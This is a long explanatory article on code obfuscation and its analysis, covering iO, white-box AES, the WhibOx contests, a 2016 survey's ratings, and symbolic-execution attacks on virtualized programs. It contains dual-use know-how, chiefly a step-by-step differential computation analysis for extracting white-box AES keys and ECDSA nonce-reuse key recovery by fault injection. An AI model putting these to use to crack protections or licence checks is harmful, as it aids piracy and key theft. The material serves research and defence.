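In theory, obfuscated programs have become much smaller. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews the estimates. For a formula with *s* logic gates, the obfuscated size in one line of constructions initially grew as *s* to the power 10.92, and later work reduced the power to 5. For 100 gates, ignoring constant factors, that is a drop from roughly 7 × 10²¹ to 10¹⁰. Another approach needs only twice the size of the original circuit plus an amount that depends on the security level, the circuit's depth and the length of its input. These formulas describe how size grows, and the added amount can still be enormous for a tiny program.

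The most concrete recent attempt at indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) comes from Machina iO, a team within the Ethereum Foundation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) starts from functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder compute *C*(*x*) from an encrypted *x* and learn nothing else about *x*. Building iO from this also requires a way for the user to produce a suitable encryption of any input. Earlier schemes ran the encryption procedure again for every input bit, inside the disguised computation. Diamond iO instead supplies two matrices for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the user multiplies together the ones that match the input. With 64 input bits, 128 matrices cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs.

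Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the conversion step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. Conversion now takes a tiny share of the running time, while decryption takes nearly all the rest and remains a very large bottleneck. In the June 2026 revision of their abstract, they still open by calling iO "far from practical".

Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter, reports that the team's experiment needed over six hours and a 50-gigabyte file for a 4-bit circuit. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a 16-row table could list every answer. These figures may also make the method look more practical than it is. In mid-2025, Suegami (2025) said in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that the team's implementation encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, omitted the final step that turns the scheme into full iO, and used security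 settings that were possibly too optimistic. PSE's *Machina iO* (2026) sets a goal of at least 64 bits for 2026, on a roadmap that it marks as 10% complete.

The mathematics is also unsettled. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) wrote in December 2025 that every lattice-based candidate relies on new, non-standard assumptions, "many of which are known to be broken". Diamond iO needs two such assumptions. The first, evasive LWE, is a variant of the standard lattice problem in which the attacker receives extra hints. Cryptographers published attacks on some versions of it in 2025. Suegami argues that his scheme can avoid these attacks with an added rounding step or a more carefully built internal function. His team invented the second assumption, all-product LWE, and explains why a known attack doesn't apply to it, but few people have had time to look for a new one.

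### Merging a key into a cipher

A film player can't take three hours to check one input, so vendors who need to hide a key use white-box cryptography, which is fast enough to ship but has no comparable security proof. The 2001 theorem also limits white-box cryptography. Barak and colleagues constructed encryption schemes that are secure by the usual standards, but whose key anyone can compute from any program that encrypts with it. No general method can therefore hide the key of every secure cipher, although hiding the key of a particular cipher might still be possible.

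Most of the effort has gone into AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot published a white-box version of it in 2002. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. Near the start it combines each message byte *p* with a key byte *k* by XOR, then replaces the result using a fixed public table, *S*. A program can do both steps at once with a table of 256 entries:

*T*[*p*] = *S*[*p* XOR *k*].

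The key byte no longer appears anywhere in the program, but it isn't hidden. An attacker looks up *T*[0], which equals *S*[*k*], and finds that value in the public table to get *k*. The designer therefore scrambles the entries with a secret random rearrangement *g* and stores

*T′*[*p*] = *g*(*S*[*p* XOR *k*]).

The next table undoes *g*, computes its part of the cipher, and applies another rearrangement. These encodings cancel out, so the final output is correct even though each table on its own looks random.

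This did not hold up for long. *White-box cryptography*, from the European research network ECRYPT, reports that structural attacks, which exploit knowledge of how the tables fit together, broke all the published designs. Companies responded by developing secret designs of their own. Attackers then had to reverse-engineer the program before they could start on the mathematics, and this seems to have been a real obstacle for some years.

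### Recovering the key from recorded memory values

In 2016, Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen presented differential computation analysis, which made that obstacle much less important. In *White-Box Cryptography* (2017), Bos, Hubain and colleagues stress that the attacker needs no knowledge of the tables and no laborious reverse engineering. The idea comes from attacks on smart cards, where a chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is processing, and statistics over many measurements reveal the key. With software, the attacker can record the data directly. The security blog Insinuator uses the example of wbDES, a command-line challenge program from 2007 that encrypts one block with a fixed hidden key.

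Applied to a white-box version of AES, the attack goes like this:

1. Run the program on many random messages. A tool that monitors each instruction records the values the program reads from and writes to memory, and each run produces one long row of bits, called a trace.
2. Pick one byte of the key and guess its value, say 0. For each message, calculate *S*[*p* XOR 0] and note one bit of the result, such as the last.
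3. Sort the traces into two piles, according to whether this predicted bit is 0 or 1.
4. At every position in the traces, average the recorded bits in each pile and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat for all 256 possible values of the key byte, and keep the guess that produces the largest difference anywhere.

If the guess is wrong, the predicted bits are nearly unrelated to anything the program calculated, so the piles are almost random and their averages nearly equal. If the guess is right, the prediction matches a value that occurred inside the program. If the program stored that bit openly, one pile would average 1 at the bit's position in the trace and the other would average 0. The attacker doesn't need to know that position, because the calculation covers every position.

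He then does the same for the other 15 bytes. That makes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses in total, whereas trying every key would take 2¹²⁸.

The secret rearrangement *g* is meant to prevent this, but small rearrangements usually fail. Suppose *g* scrambles four bits at a time. Of the 16 possible inputs, eight have a last bit of 1. If *g* gives an output whose first bit is 1 for six of those eight, it does so for only two of the other eight. The averages are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference of 0.5 is still easy to see. The difference disappears only if the split is exactly four and four, which happens for about 38% of random rearrangements. Even then, the attacker can try other bits of the prediction and other stored bits.

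Smart cards resist the original attack by mixing fresh random numbers into every calculation. This works badly in software on a hostile machine because, as Bos and Michiels point out, the attacker can switch off the program's source of randomness. Random delays are not much better. They misalign the traces, but the attacker can also record the instructions and use them to realign the traces. According to the slides *Hiding your white box designs is not enough*, very large tables can defeat the attack. But designers tend to reuse such tables to save space, which makes other attacks possible.

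### The WhibOx contests

Since 2017, the public WhibOx contests have tested how long white-box programs can withstand attack. Designers post source code with a hidden key, and attackers try to extract it. Both sides may stay anonymous and keep their methods secret, so the entries can resemble the undisclosed designs that companies sell. A design earns points, called strawberries, according to how long it survives and how well it performs, and whoever breaks it earns the same number of points, called bananas (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022, *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*).

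The first WhibOx contest required designers to submit programs that ran AES with a 128-bit key in under a second. Attackers broke all 94 submissions, and only 13 lasted more than a day. The winning program, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, lasted 28 days, more than twice as long as any other. The same pair won the 2019 edition with 3,308 points, against 728 for the runner-up (WhibOx, 2019).

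In 2021 the organisers switched to ECDSA, a method for signing messages, and survival times collapsed. No entry lasted more than two days. Part of the reason lies in the formula for a signature. For a message with hash *h*, the program picks a one-time secret number *n*, derives a public value *r* from it, and calculates

*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *n*,

where *d* is the signing key and the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime. If a program ever uses the same *n* for two different hashes, *r* is the same both times, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

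*n* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Two ECDSA signatures on different hashes that use the same secret number *n* reveal *n*. The private key is then *d* = (*s*₁*n* − *h*₁) / *r*, where *h*₁ is the first hash and (*r*, *s*₁) is its signature. A normal program avoids reusing *n* by choosing it at random, but an attacker who runs a white-box program controls the randomness. The program can calculate *n* from the message instead, but the attacker can then sign the same message twice, altering the hash in memory before the last step of one run, and obtain two signatures with the same *n*. ECDSA programs are especially vulnerable to such deliberate faults.

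The fourth edition kept ECDSA and ran from May to September 2024. WhibOx (2024) lists a team from the French security company IDEMIA as the best designers, with 224.03 points. A team mostly of staff from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security came second with 160.15, and third place earned only 26.78. Among the attackers, the German team came first with 46 breaks and 224.03 points, while IDEMIA's team had 32 breaks and 160.15 points. The matching scores suggest that each team broke the other's best design.

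## The 2016 survey and its answer

The WhibOx contests test one kind of obfuscation against one kind of attack, key extraction. A year before the first contest, Schrittwieser and colleagues took up the broader question of which kinds of obfuscation hold up, against which kinds of analysis, and for what purpose. They surveyed published research and ran no experiments of their own.

### Fourteen scenarios

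The team classified analysts' methods separately from their goals and distinguished four methods. Pattern matching, which takes the least effort, searches a program's bytes for known sequences and ignores what the instructions do. The next three are automated static analysis, automated dynamic analysis, and human-assisted analysis, in which a person can use all of these tools and switch when one stops helping.

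The boundaries between the four categories are partly conventional. A disassembler that translates bytes in order counts as pattern matching, while one that follows jumps counts as static analysis. An attack with several stages takes the category of its first stage, so searching for patterns in disassembled code also counts as static analysis.

The analyst's aim can also be one of four things. The table applies them to the survey's example of a cipher with a built-in key, and to other programs:

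| Aim | In the cipher program | In other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Locating data | read the key | find licence keys, certificates or passwords |
| Locating code | find where the cipher starts | find a licence check, or decide whether a program is malicious |
| Extracting code | copy the decryption routine into another program | reuse part of a competitor's product |
| Understanding code | learn how a secret cipher works, to look for weaknesses in it | find security holes, or write compatible software |

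Four kinds of analysis and four aims make 16 combinations, but the team dropped two, leaving 14 scenarios. Both dropped combinations used pattern matching, one to extract code and the other to understand it. Pattern matching can locate a piece of code, but extracting it also means finding everything the code depends on, which takes static analysis. If the code depends on nothing else, extracting it is no harder than locating it. Pattern matching also doesn't help people understand code.

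In each scenario the team rated 22 classes of obfuscation: three of data obfuscation, 13 of static code rewriting and six of dynamic code rewriting. The top rating means that the obfuscation fundamentally breaks the analysis. The middle rating means that the analysis can still succeed but needs far more resources. For example, it may work on toy programs but run out of time or memory on large ones. The bottom rating means that the obfuscation adds too little to the analyst's work to justify making the program larger or slower.

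For each class, the team assumed the strongest possible obfuscator of that kind and matched it against the analysis tools of the day, allowing only small adaptations to the tools. This limit matters because an analyst who knows exactly how a disguise works can generally build a tool that removes almost all of its effect. The team didn't count the possibility of such a tool as proof that a disguise is useless, because a small change to the disguise may defeat the tool again.

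### Why small changes defeat pattern matching

The machine code of the licence check used earlier begins with the bytes 34 5A 04 07, which XOR the input with 90 and add 7. A scanner that searches for this sequence can find it in any program. In 8-bit arithmetic, adding 7 is the same as subtracting 249, so an obfuscator can replace the addition with the subtraction, which changes the bytes to 34 5A 2C F9. The check still accepts the same number, but the scanner misses it because it only compares bytes.

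In experiments from 2007, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda found that simple data obfuscation was enough to stop pattern matching from identifying data, and that control-flow flattening did the same for code. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on these results in their survey and extend the second to other ways of rewriting code, since any change to the bytes can destroy a pattern.

Even so, static code rewriting gets only the middle rating against pattern matching, because some patterns are more flexible than a fixed string of bytes. Hancock, a system that generates malware signatures automatically, standardises instructions before comparing them, so an obfuscator can't evade it just by using different registers. Scanners could use even more expressive patterns, but existing scanners are designed mainly for speed.

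Packing and virtualization leave none of the original code's structure for a pattern to match. Some worms change their appearance with each copy, but researchers had found ways to recognise them by short strings that stay the same in every copy. This detects the worm but doesn't help an analyst find a particular function inside it.

Obfuscation that confuses a disassembler doesn't hinder pattern matching when the scanner never disassembles the program.

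### Where static analysis loses its way

A static analyser can work out that subtracting 249 has the same effect as adding 7, so it copes better with small changes. Its weak point is the control flow graph, because it can't follow a value through a program without knowing the order in which instructions run. Obfuscations that hide this order therefore get the middle rating even when the analyst is only looking for data, which they don't change. Splitting or reordering the data also gets the middle rating, since existing tools can arguably trace and reassemble the pieces.

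Virtualization seems at first to defeat static analysis completely. The survey nevertheless gives it the middle rating for locating both data and code, on the strength of a 2012 paper by Kinder, one of the survey's authors. His idea is easiest to see in the virtualized licence check, where the counter `i` marks the interpreter's place among the seven numbers. An ordinary analyser keeps one record for the top of the interpreter's loop, which merges everything that *t* can be at any stage, much as happens at the dispatcher of a flattened program. Kinder's analyser keeps a separate record for each value of `i`:

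| Value of `i` at the top of the loop | What *t* holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet |
| 1 | *x* |
| 3 | *x* XOR 90 |
| 5 | (*x* XOR 90) + 7 |

The last row is the original formula. In principle, this makes the analysis as precise as it would be on the undisguised program. But Kinder had tried it only on a toy example, so the rating is based more on the method's promise than on a working tool.

In 2006, Dalla Preda and colleagues published an automatic method for removing simple opaque predicates, but acknowledged that it didn't work on others. Schrittwieser and colleagues conclude in the 2016 survey that complex opaque predicates still make it significantly harder to reconstruct the control flow graph.

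Extracting code is at least as hard as locating it, and for some obfuscations it is much harder. Flattening, for instance, makes a routine's blocks share a dispatcher with the blocks around them, so a tool extracting only the routine has to determine which parts of the shared code the routine needs. Aliasing and parallel code create similar problems. Virtualization creates so many of these problems that it moves up to the top rating for extraction. Anti-debugging and anti-disassembly tricks also get the top rating because so many of them interfere directly with the tools.

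Most data obfuscation and static rewriting get the middle rating for protecting a program from being understood. Researchers had built tools that simplify disguised code much as a compiler would, but the tools worked far better on academic examples than on real software. Scrambled names get the top rating because no tool can fully restore them. Methods that change the code at run time also resist analysis well, since a static tool cannot examine the code that eventually runs.

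### Why hidden data comes out when the program runs

Running the program removes most of these difficulties, since disguised data usually appears undisguised in memory when the program uses it. Keys also stand out because they are more random than the data around them. Shamir and van Someren showed in 1999 how to find keys by searching for this randomness, and the same search works on memory.

The survey therefore concludes that every known form of data obfuscation has only a limited practical effect against dynamic analysis, except white-box cryptography, which never reassembles the key. Bos and colleagues weakened the case for that exception the same year, when they presented differential computation analysis, an attack on white-box designs.

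Two other classes get the middle rating for protecting data: programs that need a particular environment, and programs that need a special piece of hardware. The protection lasts only until the analyst obtains the required environment or hardware, because without it he can't run the program and observe it.

Dynamic analysis is also good at locating code. An analyst can run a program twice, using the feature of interest only once, and compare the traces. For the licence check, the analyst would enter 7 and then 12. The program executes the same instructions both times until it compares the result with 100, and the traces diverge where it decides whether to accept or reject the input. Flattening the program or adding dead code hardly interferes with this. Most static rewriting was not designed to resist dynamic analysis, so it generally does little against it.

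Aligot, a 2012 tool, finds ciphers in an execution trace by comparing the inputs and outputs of parts of the trace with those of known ciphers. If one part turns a block of data and a key into exactly what AES would produce, it is almost certainly AES. Obfuscation can't easily hide this relationship, because the disguised cipher must produce the same outputs as the original.

Code that changes at run time is harder to analyse, and gets the middle rating for locating code. In 2009, Sharif and colleagues reconstructed control flow graphs from programs protected by VMProtect and Code Virtualizer. Schrittwieser and colleagues still did not give this kind of code the bottom rating, because the published attacks were mostly used to identify malicious behaviour, which is easier than finding one chosen function.

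### Why virtualization still protected code from being copied

By 2016, tools could extract code from many kinds of disguised program. One of them, TOP (2013), records the instructions a program executes and translates them into a C function that a programmer can use in new software. Its developers claimed that it worked despite packing, flattening, aliasing, dead code and several common anti-debugging tricks. With all such tools, code recorded in one run may lack something that another run needs.

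Virtualization isn't on TOP's list, and the survey gives it the highest rating against automatic extraction. It does so because Sharif and colleagues' method could locate virtualized code but didn't produce a runnable program. To copy a virtualized decryption routine into a counterfeit player, a pirate would still have had to do much of the work by hand.

This rating depends on nobody having built a good enough tool yet, so a single one could overturn it. The survey contains no argument that such a tool is impossible. But virtualization kept its reputation for some time. In the keynote *Software Protections*, Schrittwieser (2021) still called it one of the most advanced techniques for disguising machine code, while pointing the audience to a new review of automatic attacks on it.

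### Why a patient human wins

Schrittwieser and colleagues consider it safe to assume that a patient enough human analyst can break any software-only obfuscation. People solve problems creatively and adapt to what they find. Rolles described in 2009 how an analyst can defeat virtualization by studying the interpreter, extracting its invented instruction set, and translating the instructions back into machine code. Tools help with parts of this, but a person decides what to try next.

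The conclusion also follows partly from how the survey defines its categories. The human analyst may use every tool from the other three categories, so he should rarely do worse than the best of them. But his time is limited, and even an expert can get lost in a large enough program.

Scrambled names, missing library calls and broken-up class structures barely affect automatic tools, but they remove clues that people depend on. Worse, a name or structure that suggests the wrong purpose can mislead them. These three obfuscations get the middle rating against a human trying to understand a program, as do virtualization and anti-debugging tricks.

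The strongest results against human analysts come from making a program depend on a particular environment or device outside the software. Such a program can resist even a skilled analyst who doesn't have access to that environment or device. But the survey also cites a study of dongles, small hardware keys that plug into the computer, which concluded that the products then on sale gave only minimal protection.

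The survey gives white-box cryptography the middle rating against a human looking for a key, because extracting a key from even a broken design took considerably more work than reading an unprotected one out of memory.

### Skype, Dropbox and copy protection

The survey supports its claim about human analysts with examples of well-protected products that people took apart. Skype was known for its extensive obfuscation, yet Biondi and Desclaux described its internal structure in 2006. The survey also lists copy-protection systems that people had defeated: CSS for DVDs, Windows Media DRM, and HDCP for video sent to a screen.

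Dropbox's desktop program, which was written in Python and heavily obfuscated, better illustrates how such a contest unfolds. According to Węgrzyn and Kholia's conference slides, *Looking inside the (Drop) box* (2013), earlier researchers had analysed versions 1.1 to 1.5, but their method failed on version 1.6, released in November 2012. Older tools had read a program's bytecode through Python itself, and Dropbox had blocked this.

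Dropbox's strengthened obfuscation held for about nine months at most. In August 2013, *Looking Inside the (Drop) Box* (Kholia and Węgrzyn, 2013) presented new ways to get at the client's code and described an open-source version of the client. Kholia and Węgrzyn had unpacked, decrypted and decompiled the original. Silicon UK's *Researchers Gain Access To Protected Dropbox Source Code* reports that they said the method could also work on other Python programs packaged in the same way.

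Kholia and Węgrzyn also showed how to intercept the program's encrypted traffic and bypass two-factor authentication. Dropbox replied, in Threatpost's *Researchers Reverse Engineer Dropbox Client*, that the findings did not represent a vulnerability in its product. If that is right, the service remained secure even though its code was no longer secret.

These cases show that a few determined people can defeat heavy obfuscation, but not how often this happens, because analysts who give up seldom publish. Some of the cases are also less relevant to obfuscation than others. The HDCP work that the survey cites, for example, is about decrypting video streams with reconfigurable hardware, which is quite different from reading disguised code.

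### Cheap analysis and expensive analysis

So could obfuscation keep pace? Schrittwieser and colleagues answer that it depends on what the analyst wants and what he can spend.

Even basic obfuscation hindered pattern matching and light static analysis, which are almost the only methods fast enough for judging huge numbers of files quickly. The team sees this as the reason obfuscation remained so popular with malware writers.

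Obfuscation was doing badly against resource-intensive analysis. Dynamic analysis exposes much of what obfuscation hides from static analysis, and a patient expert can usually undo the rest. A company that wants to keep a valuable algorithm from a competitor faces this kind of opponent, so protecting intellectual property remained "highly challenging".

However, researchers had demonstrated most of the more demanding automatic methods only on small, specific examples, and large real programs often required more resources than the analyst had. In 2016 the defender's best protection against these methods may have been the sheer size of the program. If skilled analysis came to require far fewer resources, the first half of the conclusion would be in doubt as well as the second.

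### How far to trust the ratings

The survey is a literature review in which the team looked for published work on every combination of scenario and obfuscation, and used their own judgement where they found none. Only about 40 of the 308 cells in their table have a tick, which marks a rating that published results support. The team is open about this and describes the survey as a snapshot that is "necessarily open to interpretation".

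An earlier version shows how much room there was for interpretation. Schrittwieser's doctoral dissertation, *Hardware-assisted Code Obfuscation* (2014), uses the same 14 scenarios and three-step scale. Its prime example of pattern matching is a method that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour. It gives static rewriting the middle rating because template matching can handle only simple substitutions. The 2016 survey defines pattern matching as purely a comparison of bytes, which excludes template matching. It keeps the middle rating but gives a different reason, that scanners favour speed.

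Similar evidence also sometimes led to different verdicts. Pattern-matching tools could recognise a shape-changing worm but not find a chosen function inside it, and the survey calls finding one impossible for them unless the analyst knows how it was written. Static tools could likewise recognise a packer but not find functions inside the packed program, yet the survey gives packing only the middle rating against them. The difference probably arises because "locating code" covers both finding a routine and deciding whether a program is malicious. The second may be enough for an antivirus company, but a pirate looking for a licence check needs to find the routine.

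More seriously, the team rates each obfuscation on its own, a limit they also acknowledge. Commercial products usually combine several, and their makers recommend doing so. For instance, packing is weak against someone who can watch the program run, but anti-debugging code is designed to make watching difficult, so the two together may be stronger than either rating suggests. Rating obfuscations separately while letting the human analyst combine all his tools biases the comparison in the analyst's favour. Assuming that each obfuscator is the strongest of its kind biases it the other way, since real products often fall short of that, and nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out.

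The survey covers only programs that reach the analyst as machine code or bytecode, so it leaves out methods that make source code hard to read, such as deleting comments. The 2014 dissertation describes these methods as rarely used and of doubtful value. The 2016 survey, however, acknowledges that they matter for languages such as JavaScript, which browsers receive as source code. Its ratings are therefore of little use to a company whose product runs in a browser.

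The survey also leaves out tampering. An analyst who only wants to skip the licence check needs to locate the code and then change one jump, but the survey rates only the first step.

Most of the research on analysing disguised programs concerned malware. Many of the methods decide whether a program is malicious by detecting obfuscation, without examining what the program does. Schrittwieser and colleagues found much less work on reverse engineering ordinary commercial software, and poorer tools for it. Software pirates had more reason than researchers to try to break commercial protections, but less reason to publish their results. A high rating for a commercial protection may therefore mean that it is strong, or only that few researchers had publicly tried to break it.

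## Symbolic execution against virtual machines, 2015 to 2026

The 2016 survey gave virtualization its highest rating against automatic extraction because no published tool could turn virtualized code back into a program that runs. By 2018 a published tool could do this, at least for short functions. It relied on symbolic execution, which runs a program on an unknown value instead of a specific number.

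### Running the check on an unknown

Suppose a tool runs the licence check without choosing a value for *x*. It goes through the machine code one instruction at a time and writes down a formula for what the register `al` holds:

| Instruction | What `al` holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | *x* |
| `xor al, 90` | *x* XOR 90 |
| `add al, 7` | (*x* XOR 90) + 7 |

Since *x* is unknown, the comparison with 100 could succeed or fail, so the tool has two paths to follow. The path to acceptance requires (*x* XOR 90) + 7 = 100. This requirement is the path condition, and in a longer program each branch would add another requirement to it. The tool passes the condition to a solver.

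Solvers commonly treat the eight bits of *x* as eight separate unknowns. In binary, 90 is 01011010, 7 is 00000111 and 100 is 01100100. The sum must end in 0 and 7 ends in 1, so *x* XOR 90 must end in 1, and the addition carries a 1. Since 90 ends in 0, the last bit of *x* is 1. Working leftwards in the same way gives 00000111, so *x* is 7. If the analyst adds the condition that *x* is not 7, the solver finds no solution, which proves that the program accepts no other number. Harder formulas force the solver to guess bits and backtrack, which can take far too long.

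Most deobfuscation tools use a variant called dynamic symbolic execution, which combines the formulas with real runs. The tool might start with 12, which the program rejects, and record the path condition for rejection. It then reverses that condition and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other path. The solver returns 7, and the tool runs the program on 7 to cover the second path. Packed code is not a major obstacle, because it unpacks itself during the run. When the tool can't express a step as a formula, it can use the value it recorded.

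### The same check inside an interpreter

A trace of the virtualized check, which was the list 17, 203, 90, 64, 7, 9, 100, mixes the interpreter's work with the original calculation. To separate them, a tool marks the input, then marks every value that the program calculates from a marked value. This is known as taint analysis. In the trace below, an asterisk shows each step that depends on *x*:

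```
  i = 0
  read code[0], which is 17
  go to case 17
* t = x
  i = 1
  read code[1], which is 203
  go to case 203
  read code[2], which is 90
* t = t XOR 90
  i = 3
  read code[3], which is 64
  go to case 64
  read code[4], which is 7
* t = t + 7
  i = 5
  read code[5], which is 9
  go to case 9
  read code[6], which is 100
* compare t with 100
```

Only four of the 19 steps have an asterisk. The other 15 give the same results whatever number the user types, so the tool can replace those results with constants. This leaves a comparison of (*x* XOR 90) + 7 with 100, and the solver again finds *x* = 7.

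The tool didn't need to identify 203 as XOR, or even detect that the program contains an interpreter. Encrypting the seven numbers wouldn't protect the program, because the decryption doesn't depend on *x* either, and its result would appear in the trace as an ordinary 90. But the method depends on accurate marking. Marking too little turns parts of the real calculation into constants, and marking too much leaves pieces of the interpreter in the result.

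### Recovering the shape of commercially protected programs

*A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code* (2015), by Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, applied this idea to four commercial obfuscators. Obfuscators mix bits from different values, which made ordinary marking too coarse, so the team marked each bit separately and recorded which input it came from. This helps with a formula such as *x* XOR *x*, which is calculated from *x* but always equals 0. Because the record shows that both halves have the same source, a tool can detect that the result doesn't depend on the input.

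A tool can also simplify a trace too much. Suppose a program multiplies together all the whole numbers up to its input. When run on 3, it calculates 1 × 1, then 1 × 2, then 2 × 3. Each step looks like arithmetic on constants, so a tool could reduce the whole program to "print 6", which is correct for this run but doesn't show how the program handles other inputs. Yadegari and colleagues stopped their tool from carrying a constant past a decision that depends on the input, such as whether to repeat the loop.

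They tested the tool on nine pieces of malware and two programs of their own. Since they had the originals, they could compare control flow graphs by counting how many blocks and jumps they would need to add or delete to turn one graph into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / (size of graph 1 + size of graph 2),

where size is the number of blocks plus the number of jumps. The licence check has three blocks and two jumps, so its size is 5. A recovered version with one extra block and one extra jump would have size 7, and its similarity would be 1 − 2/12, or about 83%. The averages were close to that:

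| Obfuscator | Similarity to the original when obfuscated | After deobfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | 23.0% | 86.6% |
| EXECryptor | 8.7% | 86.4% |
| Themida | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| VMProtect | 16.9% | 81.2% |

VMProtect also produced the worst single result, 46% on a data-compression program. The Themida average covers only nine programs because the team's tracing software crashed on the other two. Putting one interpreter inside another made little difference to similarity, which stayed between 81% and 88% in four tests with two or three levels. The largest trace, with 56.6 million instructions, took 79 minutes to simplify.

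These are strong results against commercial products, but the tool recovered a graph of roughly the right shape, not a working program. The tool can calculate inputs for further runs, but the graph lacks any branch it never observes. Such a graph may be enough for someone who wants to know what a piece of malware does, but a pirate who wants to reuse a routine needs more.

### Branches that never run

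Dynamic symbolic execution can prove that a program can reach a branch, by finding an input that leads there. Detecting an opaque predicate requires proving that no input leads to a given branch. Searching a million paths without finding such an input doesn't prove the branch unreachable if the program has more paths, and the tool cannot enumerate them all, as Bardin (2017) noted in his conference slides.

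In *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes*, David, Bardin and Marion (2016) avoid this problem by starting at the suspicious branch and working backwards through a limited number of instructions. An earlier version of the licence check had a decoy formula that would run only if *x* × (*x* + 1) were odd. The last few instructions before that branch do the addition, the multiplication and the test. Their tool uses the solver to look for an 8-bit *x* that makes the product odd, and the solver shows that none exists. Whatever the program did earlier, a path that ends with these instructions can't enter the decoy, so the tool can delete the decoy without exploring the rest of the program.

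The method looks back only a limited distance, so it can miss a predicate that depends on a value set further back. The solver treats that value as unknown and may find a solution that could never occur in practice, in which case the tool leaves the decoy in place. A predicate based on the Collatz loop should be difficult for the same reason, since no fixed number of instructions covers every possible run of the loop. David (2016), in *Code Deobfuscation Intertwining Dynamic Static And Symbolic Approaches*, reports that the method nevertheless worked on real malware, detecting several kinds of obfuscation in packers and stripping the obfuscation from a program called X-Tunnel. This is a considerable advance on the 2006 tool on which the survey based its assessment of opaque predicates.

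### From traces back to a working program

In *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (2016), Banescu, Collberg and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of how much the other standard transformations slow symbolic execution down. They found that many of them, including virtualization, "stand little chance". Deobfuscators easily handled any change that kept the program's behaviour exactly the same, but changes that altered it in subtle, acceptable ways could defeat them. In a later experiment on nearly the same collection of programs, each between 11 and 24 lines long, flattening and disguised arithmetic made exploring all the paths at most ten times slower. That matters little when exploring the original program takes a couple of seconds.

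Salwan, Bardin and Potet, in *Symbolic deobfuscation* (2018), rebuilt runnable programs. An analyst first has to identify the input by hand. The tool then runs the function on a random input, marks the steps that depend on it, and turns them into a formula. It uses the solver to find inputs that reach other branches and repeats the process for each path. Finally, it joins the formulas with if-else conditions and compiles them into a new program. The compiler can target a different kind of processor from the original program's.

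Salwan and colleagues used Tigress, the academic obfuscator, to apply 46 virtualization settings to each of 20 hash functions, producing 920 protected programs. They compared each rebuilt program with its protected version on about 4,000 inputs, and the outputs always matched. They also checked 50 programs by hand. On average, a function had 196 instructions originally, 1,205 after protection and 119 after recovery. The recovered versions were often shorter than the originals because the tool uses constants to replace all setup computations that don't depend on the input.

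The attack took less than five seconds on a laptop for about 80% of the programs. The hardest, the hash function MD5 inside two nested interpreters, took about 70 minutes. The laptop could not handle a third interpreter, but the team solved that case on a rented server. The attacker's time grew in proportion to the number of instructions the protected program executed, so a defender could get more protection only by making the program slower. MD5 ran 10 times slower with one interpreter, 100 times slower with two and 6,800 times slower with three.

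The team also tried the Tigress Challenge, a public set of 35 virtualized hash functions in seven groups of five. Only the easiest group had a known solution. Their tool solved five groups, or 25 functions. In the most demanding case, it reduced a trace of 140 million instructions to 320 in a little over two hours. The other ten functions generate machine code while they run, which the tool didn't support.

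This removes the main reason for the survey's top rating, but only for a narrow class of programs. Each of the 20 hash functions had one or two paths, so one or two traces were enough to recover the whole function. Salwan and colleagues consider their tool complete only for programs with fewer than about 100 paths and no memory access whose address depends on the input. The second condition rules out the white-box AES designs described earlier, because the message determines which table entries they read. Large applications have far too many paths. But a licence check or a secret formula might well qualify, and developers are most likely to virtualize those parts.

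Salwan and colleagues conclude that virtualization is still a very good defence against human attackers, but no longer against automated ones unless the developer accepts a very slow program. The survey had rated it stronger against automated attackers than against human ones.

### Giving the tool too many paths

Defenders had mostly tried to make the solver's formulas harder, for example by disguising arithmetic. Ollivier, Bardin and colleagues (2019), in *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free*, left the formulas alone and multiplied the paths. Their main trick, For, replaces a plain assignment such as `t = x` with a loop:

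```
t = 0
repeat x times:
    t = t + 1
```

The result is the same, but the program now asks "is the loop finished?" after every turn, and the answer depends on *x*. If *x* is one byte, the loop can run anywhere from 0 to 255 times, so there are 256 paths where there was one. A second loop on a different input byte gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations. In general,

number of paths = 256*ᵏ*

for *k* loops on *k* independent bytes. Five loops give about 1.1 trillion paths. The program itself follows only one of these, so it makes at most 5 × 255 = 1,275 extra turns.

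A single loop over a 32-bit number would also produce billions of paths, but it could need billions of iterations, and this version slowed the test programs by a factor of more than 2,000. Splitting the number into bytes still multiplies the paths but avoids the long loops.

A simpler defence, Split, adds ordinary conditions such as "if *x* is greater than 60". Each condition at most doubles the number of paths, but every path still covers many values of *x*, and the solver can search them all at once. An attacker looking for a secret number may therefore need to examine only a few paths. The For defence allows only one value of the byte on each path, so the tool has to try the values one by one.

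Ollivier and colleagues tested the defences with KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool. They gave KLEE up to three hours to explore all the paths of 46 small programs, and up to an hour to find a secret input in 15 of them:

| Protection | Exploration timed out | Secret search timed out | Average slowdown of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interpreter | 0 of 46 | 0 of 15 | 1.5 times |
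| Two nested interpreters | 1 of 46 | 0 of 15 | 15 times |
| Three nested interpreters | 5 of 46 | 2 of 15 | 1,600 times |
| For, three loops | 30 of 46 | 8 of 15 | 1.1 times |
| For, five loops | 46 of 46 | 15 of 15 | 1.3 times |

Split with 17 conditions stopped KLEE from exploring 18 programs but hid the secret in only two. On seven larger programs, including AES, DES and MD5, five loops again defeated KLEE every time, even when it had 24 hours for exploration and eight hours to find the secret. The loops slowed the programs by about 10%. KLEE worked from source code, which a real attacker usually lacks.

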